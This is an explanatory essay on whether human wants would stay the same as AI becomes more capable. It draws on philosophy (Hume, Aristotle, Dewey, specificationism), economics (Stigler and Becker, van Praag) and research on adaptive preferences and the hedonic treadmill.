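# Do human goals stay the same however capable AI becomes?

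## What does it mean to say that human goals do not depend on AI capability?

The independence claim, as we will call it, is that what people want does not depend on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are. Many people who think about the future of AI assume this. They expect a person in 2040 to want roughly what a person wants now, such as company, health and something worth doing, but to have far better means of getting it. Much planning relies on the same assumption. Anyone who designs schools or pensions for a world of very capable machines has to guess what people in that world will want, and the easiest guess is that they will want the same things as today.

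Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, nearly states the claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He thinks humanity is close to building superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Even so, he thinks that life in the 2030s may stay fairly similar in the ways that matter most, because people will go on loving their families, making creative things, playing games and swimming in lakes. But later in the essay he predicts that people will find "new things to do and new things to want", and that their expectations will rise along with their abilities.

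Both predictions are consistent with human wants staying the same only if some wants are more basic than others, and the new things people want are new ways of getting something they wanted all along. If people simply added new wants to their old ones, their wants would have changed, and the new ones would compete with the old for limited time. Altman seems to have the more basic wants in mind. He describes people as "hard-wired to care about other people", and he imagines a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago who looks at modern jobs and sees only games. The farmer and the office worker want very different things from a working day, but both may want to do something that matters to the people around them.

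### Wants, options and choices

Philosophers describe this difference in depth by distinguishing final goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which she wants because they help to bring about something else. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a way to tell them apart in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Willing an action as a means is "only secondary", Hume wrote, and rests on a belief that the action will produce the thing desired. A person who finds that belief false becomes indifferent to the action. For example, someone who goes to the gym purely to lower her blood pressure will stop caring about the gym if she learns that it doesn't help, while someone who loves the gym will keep going.

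Economists add two more terms. A person's preference ordering is her ranking of possible outcomes from better to worse. Her feasible set is the outcomes she can bring about. Her choice depends on both, because she picks the feasible outcome she ranks highest after accounting for what she would have to give up to get it.

AI capability is the range and difficulty of tasks that an AI system can do, whatever people use it for. It most directly affects feasible sets, by adding new outcomes and making existing ones easier to achieve. A common measure of capability is the "50% time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explains it as the time that humans need for the software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability.

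In late 2026, AI capability is rising quickly and unevenly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours in October, up from 23% in March. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress for METR too. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that AI does much worse on real research work than the famous trend lines imply. The independence claim covers systems of any capability, including superintelligence, so observations made in 2026 can test only the lower part of that range.

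### The reader who stops learning Korean

Suppose a reader is curious about a Korean novel that nobody has translated. She values reading it in the original at 10, reading it in translation at 8 and not reading it at 0. To learn Korean, she would have to give up things she values at 7 on the same scale, mostly her evenings. Then AI systems become good enough to translate novels, and she has to give up only 1 to get a translation.

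| Option | Value | Cost | Value minus cost | Open to her before AI? | Open to her with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Korean and read the original | 10 | 7 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Read an AI translation | 8 | 1 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Leave the novel unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

She studies before AI because 3 is more than 0, and stops once she has AI because 7 is more than 3. The values in the table are the same in both cases, and she would still pick the original if both versions took no effort. AI changed her options but not how she ranks them, so her change in behaviour doesn't by itself show a change in what she wants. A friend who saw only the abandoned grammar book could wrongly conclude that she had lost interest in Korean.

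One way to test whether her wants have changed is to take the translator away, because while she has it she behaves the same either way. If her wants are the same, she goes back to studying. But if a year of effortless reading has lowered her interest in the original from 10 to 6, studying would have a net value of −1, and she would leave the novel unread. The test can still mislead. If she has forgotten so much Korean that the effort of starting again would be 11, she won't study, even though she values the novel as much as before.

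An observer could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real change in what she wanted. If her interest in the original had slipped from 10 to 8 before any translator existed, she would have kept studying, since 1 is still more than 0.

The example also assumes that she cares only about the novel. If she also valued knowing Korean for its own sake, and that were worth more than 4 to her, studying would be worth more than 7 and she would keep studying even with the translator on her phone. So we can't tell whether AI has changed what she wants without a full enough description of what she wanted before.

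Real data on AI use have the same problem. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* covers business customers from 20 April to 22 November 2026, when the company released several stronger models. Weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for its large reasoning models and 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. Across 19 types of department, use of the top models tended to grow faster where one new model had improved more on a test of workplace tasks (a correlation of 0.34). Workers would behave this way if they had the same goals and a better tool, or if they had become more ambitious. We can't distinguish these explanations by counting requests, because the counts measure only what workers chose to do.

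### Three readings of the independence claim

"What people want does not depend on how capable AI is" can be a point about concepts, a prediction or a piece of advice. A person can accept one of these and reject the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

On the conceptual reading, ability and wanting are different things. The Korean example already relies on this distinction, since its table lists what the reader values in one column and what she can do in others. The usual authority is Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", meaning that the passions supply the ends and reasoning finds the means. No survey could refute the conceptual reading. A critic would have to analyse the concepts, for instance by finding wants that cannot be described without mentioning what others can do, such as the wish to be the only person who can do something.

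Even if the conceptual reading is true, little follows from it about whether AI will change human goals. Height and weight are different quantities, but tall people still tend to weigh more. On Hume's own account, AI could change many desires. He says that he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and that the longing stops when someone convinces him of his mistake. A machine that was good at correcting mistakes could end many such longings. Hume's separation of reason from passion also allows that habit, company or convenience might change a passion without any reasoning.

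It is easy to confuse the conceptual reading with an idea from the literature on AI risk. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The intelligence and the goal in that thesis belong to the same agent. The independence claim pairs the capability of a machine with the wants of the people who live alongside it. Bostrom could be right that a superintelligence might want anything whatever, and its arrival might still transform what humans want. He could equally be wrong while human wants stayed exactly where they were. (The orthogonality thesis does have a human counterpart, which asks whether a person who became wiser or better informed would keep her goals, but that is a question about her own intelligence and not about the machine's.)

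On the causal reading, the claim is a prediction that people's wants will not change as a result of AI systems becoming more capable. To test this, historians can study how earlier technologies affected people's values, and social scientists can follow the same people before and after they start using AI, or compare them with similar people who do not use it. As the Korean example shows, such studies need some way of holding people's options fixed in order to detect changes in the ranking.

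The causal reading is harder to defend the more it covers. If it covers every want, a single person who takes up a new hobby because of an AI system refutes it, and Altman himself abandons it when he predicts that there will be new things to want. It is far more plausible if it covers only final goals, but it is still unclear whether reordering those goals counts as changing them. Someone who used to put her work before her friends might come to put her friends first. She would still have the same final goals, but her preference ordering, and probably her life, would be quite different.

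On the normative reading, growing AI capability gives people no reason to change what they want. Observing what people go on to do can't settle whether this is true, because people change their wants without good reason and also keep wants they have good reason to drop. Altman, for example, complains that the algorithms behind social media feeds understand users' short-term preferences very well and exploit something in the brain that overrides long-term preference. If such a feed leaves a man craving to scroll, the technology has changed what he wants without giving him a reason to want it.

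A follower of Hume can argue for the normative reading as follows. If reason only serves the passions, then learning how capable a machine is can show a person that she has chosen poor means, but not that one of her final goals was a mistake. It is less clear how much of this Hume would endorse. In a commentary on the passage, the philosopher G. J. Mattey finds the words "ought only to be" puzzling and suggests that Hume may mean only that we ought to regard reason as a slave because inference is all it does. On that reading, the sentence describes what reasoning is and gives no advice about which goals to keep. The argument also won't persuade anyone who thinks some final goals are more worth having than others, since a goal's worth might well depend on what the world already contains.

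### The historical version

The boldest form of the causal reading comes from Ahn Kyungae, who argues in a paper on the AI transition that people have wanted the same things for five thousand years: security, recognition, belonging, and some sense of what the future holds. In Ahn's view, people use new tools to pursue these goals. Ahn expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier expansions in what people could do. More people will become capable, value will shift from carrying out work to judging what work to do, and existing institutions will absorb the newly capable.

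Ahn draws on writers such as Charles Tilly, who studied five centuries of state formation, and Max Weber, who distinguished technical competence from the authority of an office. Such work may well support the forecast about institutions, but it is weaker support for the claim that human wants stay constant, because a history of how states formed does not measure what their subjects cared about.

The words used to name these goals are also too broad. "Recognition" covers both a medieval knight's wish for glory and a teenager's wish for followers. If those count as the same want, it is hard to think of any future behaviour that would show a new one. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say in advance how different two wishes can be before they count as separate wants. They would also have to show that the narrower wish is instrumental. By Hume's test, the knight's wish for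 glory in battle is instrumental only if he would lose interest in it once he found that it brought him no recognition, and some knights presumably loved the fighting itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, makes a similar complaint about Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He points out that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and played games, so a future in which people still do so could differ from the present as much as the present differs from the Bronze Age. That these wants have lasted three thousand years is some evidence that the wants on Altman's list are robust. But they lasted through changes to almost everything else about how people lived, so knowing that they will persist gives us very little idea of what people will spend their days trying to do.

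Mowshowitz's second objection bears on the argument from history. Altman reasons that people found new things to do after earlier technologies and will do so again. Mowshowitz replies that earlier tools gave humans more to do by making them more capable, whereas a superintelligence would do the new jobs too, except where something only counts if a human does it. If he is right, Ahn's historical evidence comes entirely from tools that people had to operate themselves, and it is a much weaker guide to what people will want once tools can work without them.

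## Can ends stay fixed while the means to them change?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing. A person can wish for something impossible, such as never dying, or for something she can't influence, such as a particular athlete winning a race. But she can choose only what she thinks she can bring about by her own efforts. We wish mainly for ends and choose the means to them. In Aristotle's example, we wish to be healthy and choose the acts that will make us healthy.

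For Aristotle, deliberation connects the wish to the choice. A doctor takes healing his patient as a given end and works backwards, asking what would bring it about, and what would bring that about in turn, until he arrives at something he can do now. If a step is impossible, he gives up the search. Aristotle adds that what is possible for us includes what our friends could do on our behalf, since their action starts with us. A capable AI system would extend what is possible for a person in much the same way. A historian who could once only wish to read every letter in a foreign archive could now choose to, and her wish could stay exactly the same.

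Aristotle claims only that people take their ends for granted while they deliberate about means, which is compatible with their ends changing over a lifetime. He also thinks that what seems noble or pleasant to someone depends on her character, and that people acquire their characters through what they repeatedly do. If AI changed what people do all day, it could gradually change their characters and therefore their ends.

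### What the Humean theory rules out

Followers of Hume have a stronger reason to expect fixed ends. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu states the modern theory as two propositions. The first is that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if the reasoning starts from a desire. In Sinhababu's later account, reasoning creates a desire for a means by combining a desire for an end with a belief that the means would make the end more likely. It removes the desire for the means by breaking up that combination.

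Suppose a man wants a driving licence because it would help him visit his sister, who lives an hour away by road. Then he gets a car that drives itself. A licence would no longer help him visit her, so he stops wanting one, but he wants to see her as much as before. If AI affected people only in this way, it would change only their instrumental goals.

The theory's second proposition is about reasoning, so it leaves open whether AI will affect people in other ways. According to a review of Sinhababu's *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that believing and reasoning alone cannot change intrinsic desires, which are desires for final goals. He thinks more laborious methods often fail too, which leaves room for some to succeed.

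Hume's own account allows new technology to change our ends as well as the means to them. He writes that we come to desire an object when we expect pleasure from it, and that the desire then spreads to whatever would cause the object. We discover those causes by reasoning, but something must first lead us to expect pleasure, and a new technology could do that. Someone who has never improvised music with a machine that follows her playing doesn't know what it is like. After one evening she might long to do it again, and that longing would come from the experience rather than from inference.

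A Humean could reply that she wanted pleasure all along and that the machine is a new means to it. Hume gives this some support, since he lists a general appetite for good among the calm desires that people easily mistake for reason. But a final goal that broad stays constant through almost any change in how people live. Hume's list also includes benevolence, resentment and kindness to children, which he regards as instincts. He says that resentment can make him wish harm on someone with no thought of his own pleasure or advantage.

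Rationalists about motivation reject the second proposition. They think a person can start wanting to do something because she has come to believe it is worth doing, even if it serves nothing she wanted before. If they are right, a machine could give people new final goals by convincing them that those goals are worth pursuing.

### Constant tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) make a bolder case for fixed ends. They propose that tastes do not change capriciously or differ importantly between people. They interpret the Latin proverb to mean that there is no arguing about tastes for the same reason that there is no arguing about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Callahan (2001), in an article with the same title, finds this startling. If he had liked chocolate ice cream last year and liked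 vanilla now, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed.

Stigler and Becker can make their claim because the tastes they mean are for what they call "commodities", not for market goods like ice cream. They think people buy market goods in order to produce these commodities, which are what people really want. A household has a utility function U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), which represents how it ranks outcomes, and each Z is a commodity such as a good meal or an evening's company. The household makes each commodity out of market goods, its members' time, their skills and other inputs. Shops don't sell these commodities, but each has a "shadow price", which is the time and money the household must spend to produce a little more of it. The function U stays constant, so when people's behavior changes, the economist looks for a change in their incomes or shadow prices.

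Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker describe the same man with a utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation he enjoys and Z is everything else. M depends on t, the time he spends listening, and S, his skill as a listener. S depends in turn on his education and on how much music he has appreciated in the past. Stigler and Becker call this kind of skill "consumption capital".

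The shadow price of appreciation for a listener at a given age is w/MP − A, where w is his hourly wage, MP is the extra appreciation he gets from another hour of listening, and A is the value of the time that listening now will save him later by making him a better listener. As his skill grows, MP rises and the shadow price tends to fall. It may rise again in old age, because A shrinks as he has fewer years left to benefit. He consumes more appreciation as he gains experience because its shadow price falls, while his utility function, U, stays the same.

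Suppose he could earn £20 an hour by working instead of listening, and an hour of Bach gives him one unit of appreciation at age 20 and four at age 40. If we ignore A, a unit costs him £20 in lost earnings at 20 and £5 at 40. Whether he also spends more time listening depends on how strongly he responds to the lower price. If he goes from 5 units a week to 40, he will listen for ten hours a week instead of five. If he goes only to 10, he will need just two and a half hours.

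Experience has the opposite effect with heroin. Past use reduces a person's capacity for euphoria, so they need more of the drug to get the same euphoria. An addict whose demand for euphoria barely responds to its price will take more heroin and get less euphoria, even though their tastes have not changed.

The theory explains why someone with good machine translation would stop learning Korean, and it also explains some apparent changes in taste. A man who lets an AI system write all his letters stops building up the skill, so writing a good letter takes him more effort each year. He may say that he has lost his taste for writing, but on this theory his taste is the same and writing has become harder for him. Stigler and Becker also argue that older people respond less to permanent changes in their environment, because their skills suit the old one and they have fewer years to benefit from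 new skills. So if young people reorganise their lives around AI and their grandparents do not, the two generations may still want the same things.

### Could any behaviour refute the theory?

An obvious objection is that a theory like this can fit anything. The person who went from chocolate to vanilla may have built up some skill in appreciating vanilla, but nobody can measure that skill separately from the eating it explains. Stigler and Becker suggest that people buy new fashions to produce "social distinction", which is about as hard to measure. They even call their own hypothesis trivial, in the sense that it only requires economists to apply ordinary economic logic as widely as they can.

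Stigler and Becker reply that explanations based on changing tastes are even less constrained. Tastes can shift in any direction at any time, whereas an explanation based on prices has to fit the rule that people buy less of something when it becomes more expensive. They also make predictions that could prove false, for example that when prices rise, addicts will cut back only a little on a harmful addiction, such as heroin, but much more on a beneficial one, such as music.

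If researchers found the opposite, however, they would refute only a particular account of how people produce euphoria or appreciation. An economist could write down a different production function and still assume that tastes are constant. This makes the constancy of tastes look like a rule for doing research. Stigler and Becker more or less accept that description, since they say that economists should choose between their view and the usual one by which is more productive. It may be an excellent rule for economists, but it would then be no evidence about what people will want after living with capable AI for twenty years.

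Data on music also leave the question open. *Demand*, a survey of research on the arts, cites Italian data in which Favaro and Frateschi found that people who make music listen to many kinds of it, while everyone else mostly listens to pop. Playing an instrument may have made the musicians better listeners, as Stigler and Becker would say. But *Demand* describes a rival theory, "learning by consuming", in which people find out how much they like a kind of music by trying it. People with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument, or playing one may change what people like.

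Even if Stigler and Becker are right that tastes stay fixed, what people want in the everyday sense can still change. A listener who had no interest in a concert at 20 may look forward to it for weeks at 40. Stigler and Becker can attribute this to greater skill at appreciating music, but most people who wonder whether AI will change what they want are asking about changes of this kind. The theory also leaves it unclear why people with the same tastes end up wanting such different things. Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

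### Ends that take shape from the means

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that people begin with ends and then look for means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that a newborn baby cries from hunger without any purpose. Once she notices that crying brings milk, she cries in order to be fed, and acts for the first time with an end in view. The ends she acquires later depend on what other people allow her impulses to achieve. A child who grew up with different means would therefore have acquired different ends.

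Adults reconsider their ends when a habit runs into trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream without a thought until she discovers it gives her stomach aches. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines what each would be like and settles on the lactose-free kind because it tastes just as good and pills are a nuisance. Dewey would say she has formed a new end. A Humean won't find this very persuasive, since the woman may have wanted something delicious and painless all along and only found a better way to get it.

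Dewey has a better argument. He holds that judging something valuable means predicting, roughly, that you will like it if you try it. If so, people can discover that they were wrong about an end. For example, a teacher might have always wanted to spend her retirement travelling. An AI system books her trips, interprets for her and deals with cancelled trains, so she can be away all year. By the fourth month she would rather stay in one town long enough to get to know people there. Without the AI system, she might have believed for the rest of her life that she wanted to travel constantly. If Dewey is right, more capable AI would let people test many more of their ends, and they would presumably revise them faster.

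The Humean will answer that the teacher always wanted to belong somewhere, and that only her beliefs about travel have changed. This answer works only if her earlier want was definite enough to favour the town over the trains. Several later philosophers think final goals are often too vague for that. Aurel Kolnai argued in the 1960s that people deliberate about ends as well as means, and David Wiggins and Henry Richardson developed this idea into specificationism.

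A school-leaver who wants a good career can't look for the means to one until she decides what would count. She has to make her goal more specific, partly by looking at what is on offer. In a fishing port she might come to want her own boat, and in a city with a large hospital she might come to want to be a nurse. Nursing would be what her good career consists of, not a means to it in the way that passing an exam is. Wiggins thinks Aristotle allowed for this. In W. D. Ross's translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, choice is concerned with "means", and in another version it is concerned with "what brings about ends". The Greek phrase, literally "the things towards the end", is broad enough to also cover what an end consists of.

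Many nurses come to want nursing for itself, though someone could still insist that a nurse's final goal is a good career and that nursing is only a means to it. Suppose that after twenty years a friend convinces her that nursing was a bad career, because the pay was poor and she was never promoted. By Hume's test, she should now lose interest in nursing if she wanted it only for the sake of a good career. Many nurses would not lose interest, and they would probably never have come to want nursing for itself if they had grown up in the port.

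Specificationism does allow something to persist, since she would have wanted a good career in either place. The basic wants on Altman's list might survive superintelligence in the same way, even if most of the particular things people now care about for their own sake are replaced by others.

### Options that nobody has ranked

Evidence also suggests that people often lack a settled ranking of even simple options. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. One bet gave a very good chance of winning a small sum, and the other gave a modest chance of winning a much larger sum. Many people picked the safer bet but named a higher price for the riskier one when asked to price each. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

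A person with a fixed ranking should put the bets in the same order whether she prices them or chooses between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price think first of how much they could win, while people choosing focus more on their chance of winning. Slovic and others later argued that people often construct a preference when they have to express one. A defender of fixed rankings can say that one of the two procedures measures an existing ranking wrongly, but she then has to explain which. The result may not extend to familiar choices, such as tea or coffee, because hardly anyone has to construct those preferences each morning. But many of the options AI brings will be unfamiliar, at least at first.

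Outcomes that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. For someone's preference ordering to stay the same as more options become available to her, it must already have included the new outcomes. Stigler and Becker's theory suggests how it could. A farmer in 1850 had never considered a video call, but he valued company and his own time, and a video call provides company without a long journey. His ranking of those basic commodities implies a ranking of the call. This works as long as new options are combinations of commodities that people already rank.

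In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer gives a reason to doubt that ends will always stay fixed while the means to them change. He asks whether humans could sensibly instruct a superintelligent AI even if it were sure to obey. He expects such a system to have options that humans "could not have dreamed of", and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans working for ants and trying to do what the ants would want.

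Conitzer presents this as a series of fictional memoirs. Some of his humans may act only in ways the ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot treat the colony with an antifungal drug. Others may do whatever they like as long as they leave the anthill alone. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which do not know what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether those ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different anthills. The most ambitious humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. After some controversy, it decides that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster.

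Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer. Ants that could understand relativity would be very different from actual ants, and it is unclear why their preferences should count as what actual ants want. Philosophers raise a similar doubt about what a fully informed human would want. The Council could instead give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but then it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for them. If a superintelligence is to humans roughly as humans are to ants, a person may have no present preference among some of the things it could do for her.

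The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap between humans and AI. Ants have no language, and Conitzer takes seriously the idea that humans could keep extending their understanding through culture and AI's help, although he does not see how anyone could be confident of it. If a system could explain a new option to people, they could form a preference about it, which might add something new to their ordering. If it could not, their wants might well stay the same. The ants in the memoirs presumably still want food and safe colonies while humans rearrange the galaxy on their behalf. The independence claim would be true of them, but mainly because they do not know what has become possible.

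### Distinct things can still affect each other

None of these arguments refutes the basic distinction between being able to do something and wanting to do it. A person may want to live forever, though she can't, or have no wish to play the piano she owns, though she could. Dewey needs this distinction as much as Hume does, because new means can change people's ends only if means and ends are different things.

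What people are able to do can still affect what they want. Hume writes in the introduction to the *Treatise* that a desire vanishes as soon as we learn it is impossible to satisfy. He is explaining why readers will be content once a philosopher admits that human reason can go no further, and he remarks that despair has almost the same effect on us as enjoyment. This is surely not true of every desire. Bereaved people go on wanting the dead back, and the wish for immortality that Aristotle describes would be impossible if Hume were always right. But it does sometimes happen, as when someone stops wanting a job after learning that she can't get it.

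If people even sometimes stop wanting things they can't get, then what they can do affects what they want, much as height affects weight although the two are distinct. The conceptual distinction between ends and means therefore doesn't support the causal claim that ends stay fixed when means change. A machine that made those things attainable could bring back some of the old desires.

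## Do people adjust their wants to what they can get?

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox wants the grapes on a vine until he finds that he can't reach them, and then he decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, meaning one that has changed because of what is or is not available.

Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, the view that a society should satisfy people's wants as far as it can. By this standard, fencing off the vine seems to take nothing from the fox, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he expected to go without them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify the fence.

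If people often adjust their wants as the fox does, the causal reading of the independence claim is doubtful, because AI will greatly change what they can get.

People sometimes reshape their wants on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. A pianist who knows that she will never play concertos might set out to love accompanying a choir. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, asks how she differs from the fox, since both adjust to a limit. Colburn argues that the fox's preference has an explanation that the fox cannot be aware of. If the fox noticed that he thinks the grapes are sour because they are too high, he could hardly go on thinking so. The pianist can say exactly why she took up accompanying and still love it. The difference can't simply be that she adjusts consciously, because people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks those desires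 are suspect.

Elster also discusses counteradaptive preferences, where people want something because it is out of reach. Villagers who never used a footpath may want to walk it once the landowner locks the gate. More capable AI could end some of these wants by satisfying them. A collector who has spent years looking for a lost recording may not much want to listen to it once an AI system finds a copy.

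### Getting used to very little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry that people who are poor or oppressed adjust their wants to what they can get. They developed the capability approach, which judges how well a person's life is going by what she is able to do and be. Contentment is a poor guide because such adaptation can leave people more satisfied than their circumstances warrant, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

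Sen often cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any widows did, even though they were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men and accepted this as the way things were.

If Sen and Nussbaum are right, we can't predict what such people would want in a richer world by asking them now. Jayamma might demand equal pay once she saw other women getting it.

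However, adjusting to one's limits is often reasonable. Nussbaum gives the example of children who wish they could fly and are better off accepting that they can't. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defends this kind of adjustment with Stoic and Epicurean arguments. A person who wants what she can't get is likely to be disappointed, and she may spend time and effort on it that her other goals need. If she stops wanting it, she avoids both. She can also do this without disparaging what she can't have, as the fox did, just as someone can get over a former lover without persuading herself that he was dreadful.

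Breakey distinguishes several ways a person might respond to a hopeless desire, and they have different consequences if the desire becomes achievable. Suppose three people failed to get into a conservatory at 18, and at 50 each gets an AI tutor good enough to make them a fine musician. The first has wanted to play all her life but stopped trying because she had learned that nothing she did made any difference. The second has spent thirty years telling himself that musicians are vain and badly paid. In Breakey's view, he still has the desire but has covered it up, and he will readily admit to it once he can have what he wanted. The third stopped wanting to play, and she may have no interest in the tutor.

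If the first two start practising every evening, they are acting on an ambition they already had, though an observer might conclude that AI gave it to them. A burst of new activity after AI arrives is therefore weak evidence of new wants. The woman who ignores the tutor is the only one of the three whose wants had changed.

### When people can get more

Elster's fox adapts to having too little, but AI will mostly give people more. So it matters a great deal whether people's wants also grow with their options.

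A person's aspiration level is the standard of achievement or living that she regards as good enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the idea in 1955 to describe how people choose when they can't compare every option. Someone looking for a flat views one after another until she finds one that meets her standard. She raises that standard if good flats are easy to find and lowers it if they are scarce. Altman similarly predicts that people's expectations will rise along with their abilities.

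A person's aspiration level can rise without changing her preference ordering. The flat-hunter may always have ranked a flat with a balcony above one without, but she now has to get further up her ranking before she is content. So the independence claim could be true of people's rankings even if each improvement from AI raised their standards and left them no more satisfied.

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people normally come to expect more as their circumstances improve, until they are about as happy as they were at the start. This idea became known as the hedonic treadmill. In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 winners of the Illinois lottery with 22 people who had not won. The winners rated their happiness at 4.00 out of 5 on average and the others at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Winners also reported less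 pleasure from ordinary activities. But a study of 44 people could easily miss a real gain in happiness.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) had far better data for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. They analysed survey answers from 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, and compared players only within groups where chance had decided how much each person won. In one lottery, for example, scratch-card winners went on a television show where a further draw set the size of the prize. The survey's cover letter did not mention lotteries, so players had no obvious reason to answer as winners.

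An extra $100,000 in winnings raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It raised satisfaction with personal finances by 0.067 standard deviations. Lindqvist and colleagues estimated an effect on happiness of 0.016 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effect on life satisfaction was small but showed no sign of fading. It was 0.058 standard deviations among people who had won at least 11 years earlier.

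This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people adapt fully to every gain. The effect on financial satisfaction did shrink over time, which could be because winners came to regard more money as normal, but they were also gradually spending the prize. Winners became richer while their neighbours did not, so winning a lottery may be a poor model for what happens if AI makes everybody richer at once.

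Evidence on whole countries is more relevant, but researchers disagree about what it shows. *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, by Clark, Frijters and Shields, describes a paradox that the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974. People with higher incomes tend to be happier than others at any given time, yet average happiness in Western countries stayed flat through decades of strong growth. One explanation is that people care how their income compares with their neighbours'. Another is that their aspirations rose as fast as their incomes.

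Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox itself in 2008. Using data from many more countries, they found that life satisfaction generally rose with national income, and that Japan's flat trend came partly from changes in the survey questions. They accepted that Americans had not reported becoming happier. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that satisfaction rises and falls with booms and recessions, but that they found no link between satisfaction and economic growth over ten years or more.

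More recently, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik have argued that people change how they use the scale when they rate their lives. They used old American surveys that asked people to rate both their current lives and how their lives had been in the past. A woman might rate her life at 7 in 1960 and again at 7 in 1975, yet say in 1975 that her life in 1960 had been only a 5. Once Prati and Senik corrected for this, they found that Americans' well-being had risen substantially since the 1950s. If they are right, people's lives do feel better than before, contrary to the treadmill theory, but people now rate them by a stricter standard.

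### How much is enough?

Happiness surveys measure aspirations only indirectly. The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag asked people directly what income they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good in their own circumstances. He describes the question in *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept* (1988). If everyone had the same fixed standard, a shop assistant and a surgeon with similar families would give roughly the same amounts.

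People partly adjust the income they consider sufficient to the income they have. *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (Van Praag, 2004) reports results for 3,962 West German workers in 1997. Among households of the same size, the income that people called just sufficient was proportional to y^0.539, where y is their own income. An exponent of 0 would mean that their standard did not depend on their income, and an exponent of 1 that it rose in proportion to it. By this estimate, if someone who gets 4,000 marks says that 3,000 is sufficient, a similar person who gets 8,000 will say about 4,360. The second person therefore has about 3,640 marks more than she considers sufficient, compared with 1,000 for the first.

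Van Praag calls this effect preference drift. His estimates are usually between 0.5 and 0.6, and he says he could not confirm the complete adaptation that Brickman and Campbell suspected. He infers that people are likely to overestimate how much a raise will please them, because they judge it in advance by their current standard. The German estimate averages 0.527 over all six levels. If people's standards drift by that much after a raise, a little under half of the improvement they expected will last.

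This inference holds only if people who become richer come to think like people who are already rich. Van Praag compared people with different incomes rather than following the same people as their incomes rose. Some of his high earners may always have had expensive tastes and chosen well-paid work to afford them, in which case their wants explain their incomes rather than the reverse.

Expectations seem to matter too. In his 1988 paper, van Praag estimated how much people's standards depend on their past, present and future income. For 50-year-olds, expected future income had a weight of 0.30, and present income had almost all the rest. People who expect AI to make them rich might therefore find their present incomes inadequate before they gain anything.

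### Needs that others can't help raising

In Van Praag's German data, the amount that people called a very low income depended more on the size of their family, and less on their own income, than the amount they called a very good one. He interprets the effect of family size as reflecting real needs, and the effect of own income as reflecting a psychological reference point. He concludes that as people become richer, their real needs become less pressing and their standards depend more on what they are used to.

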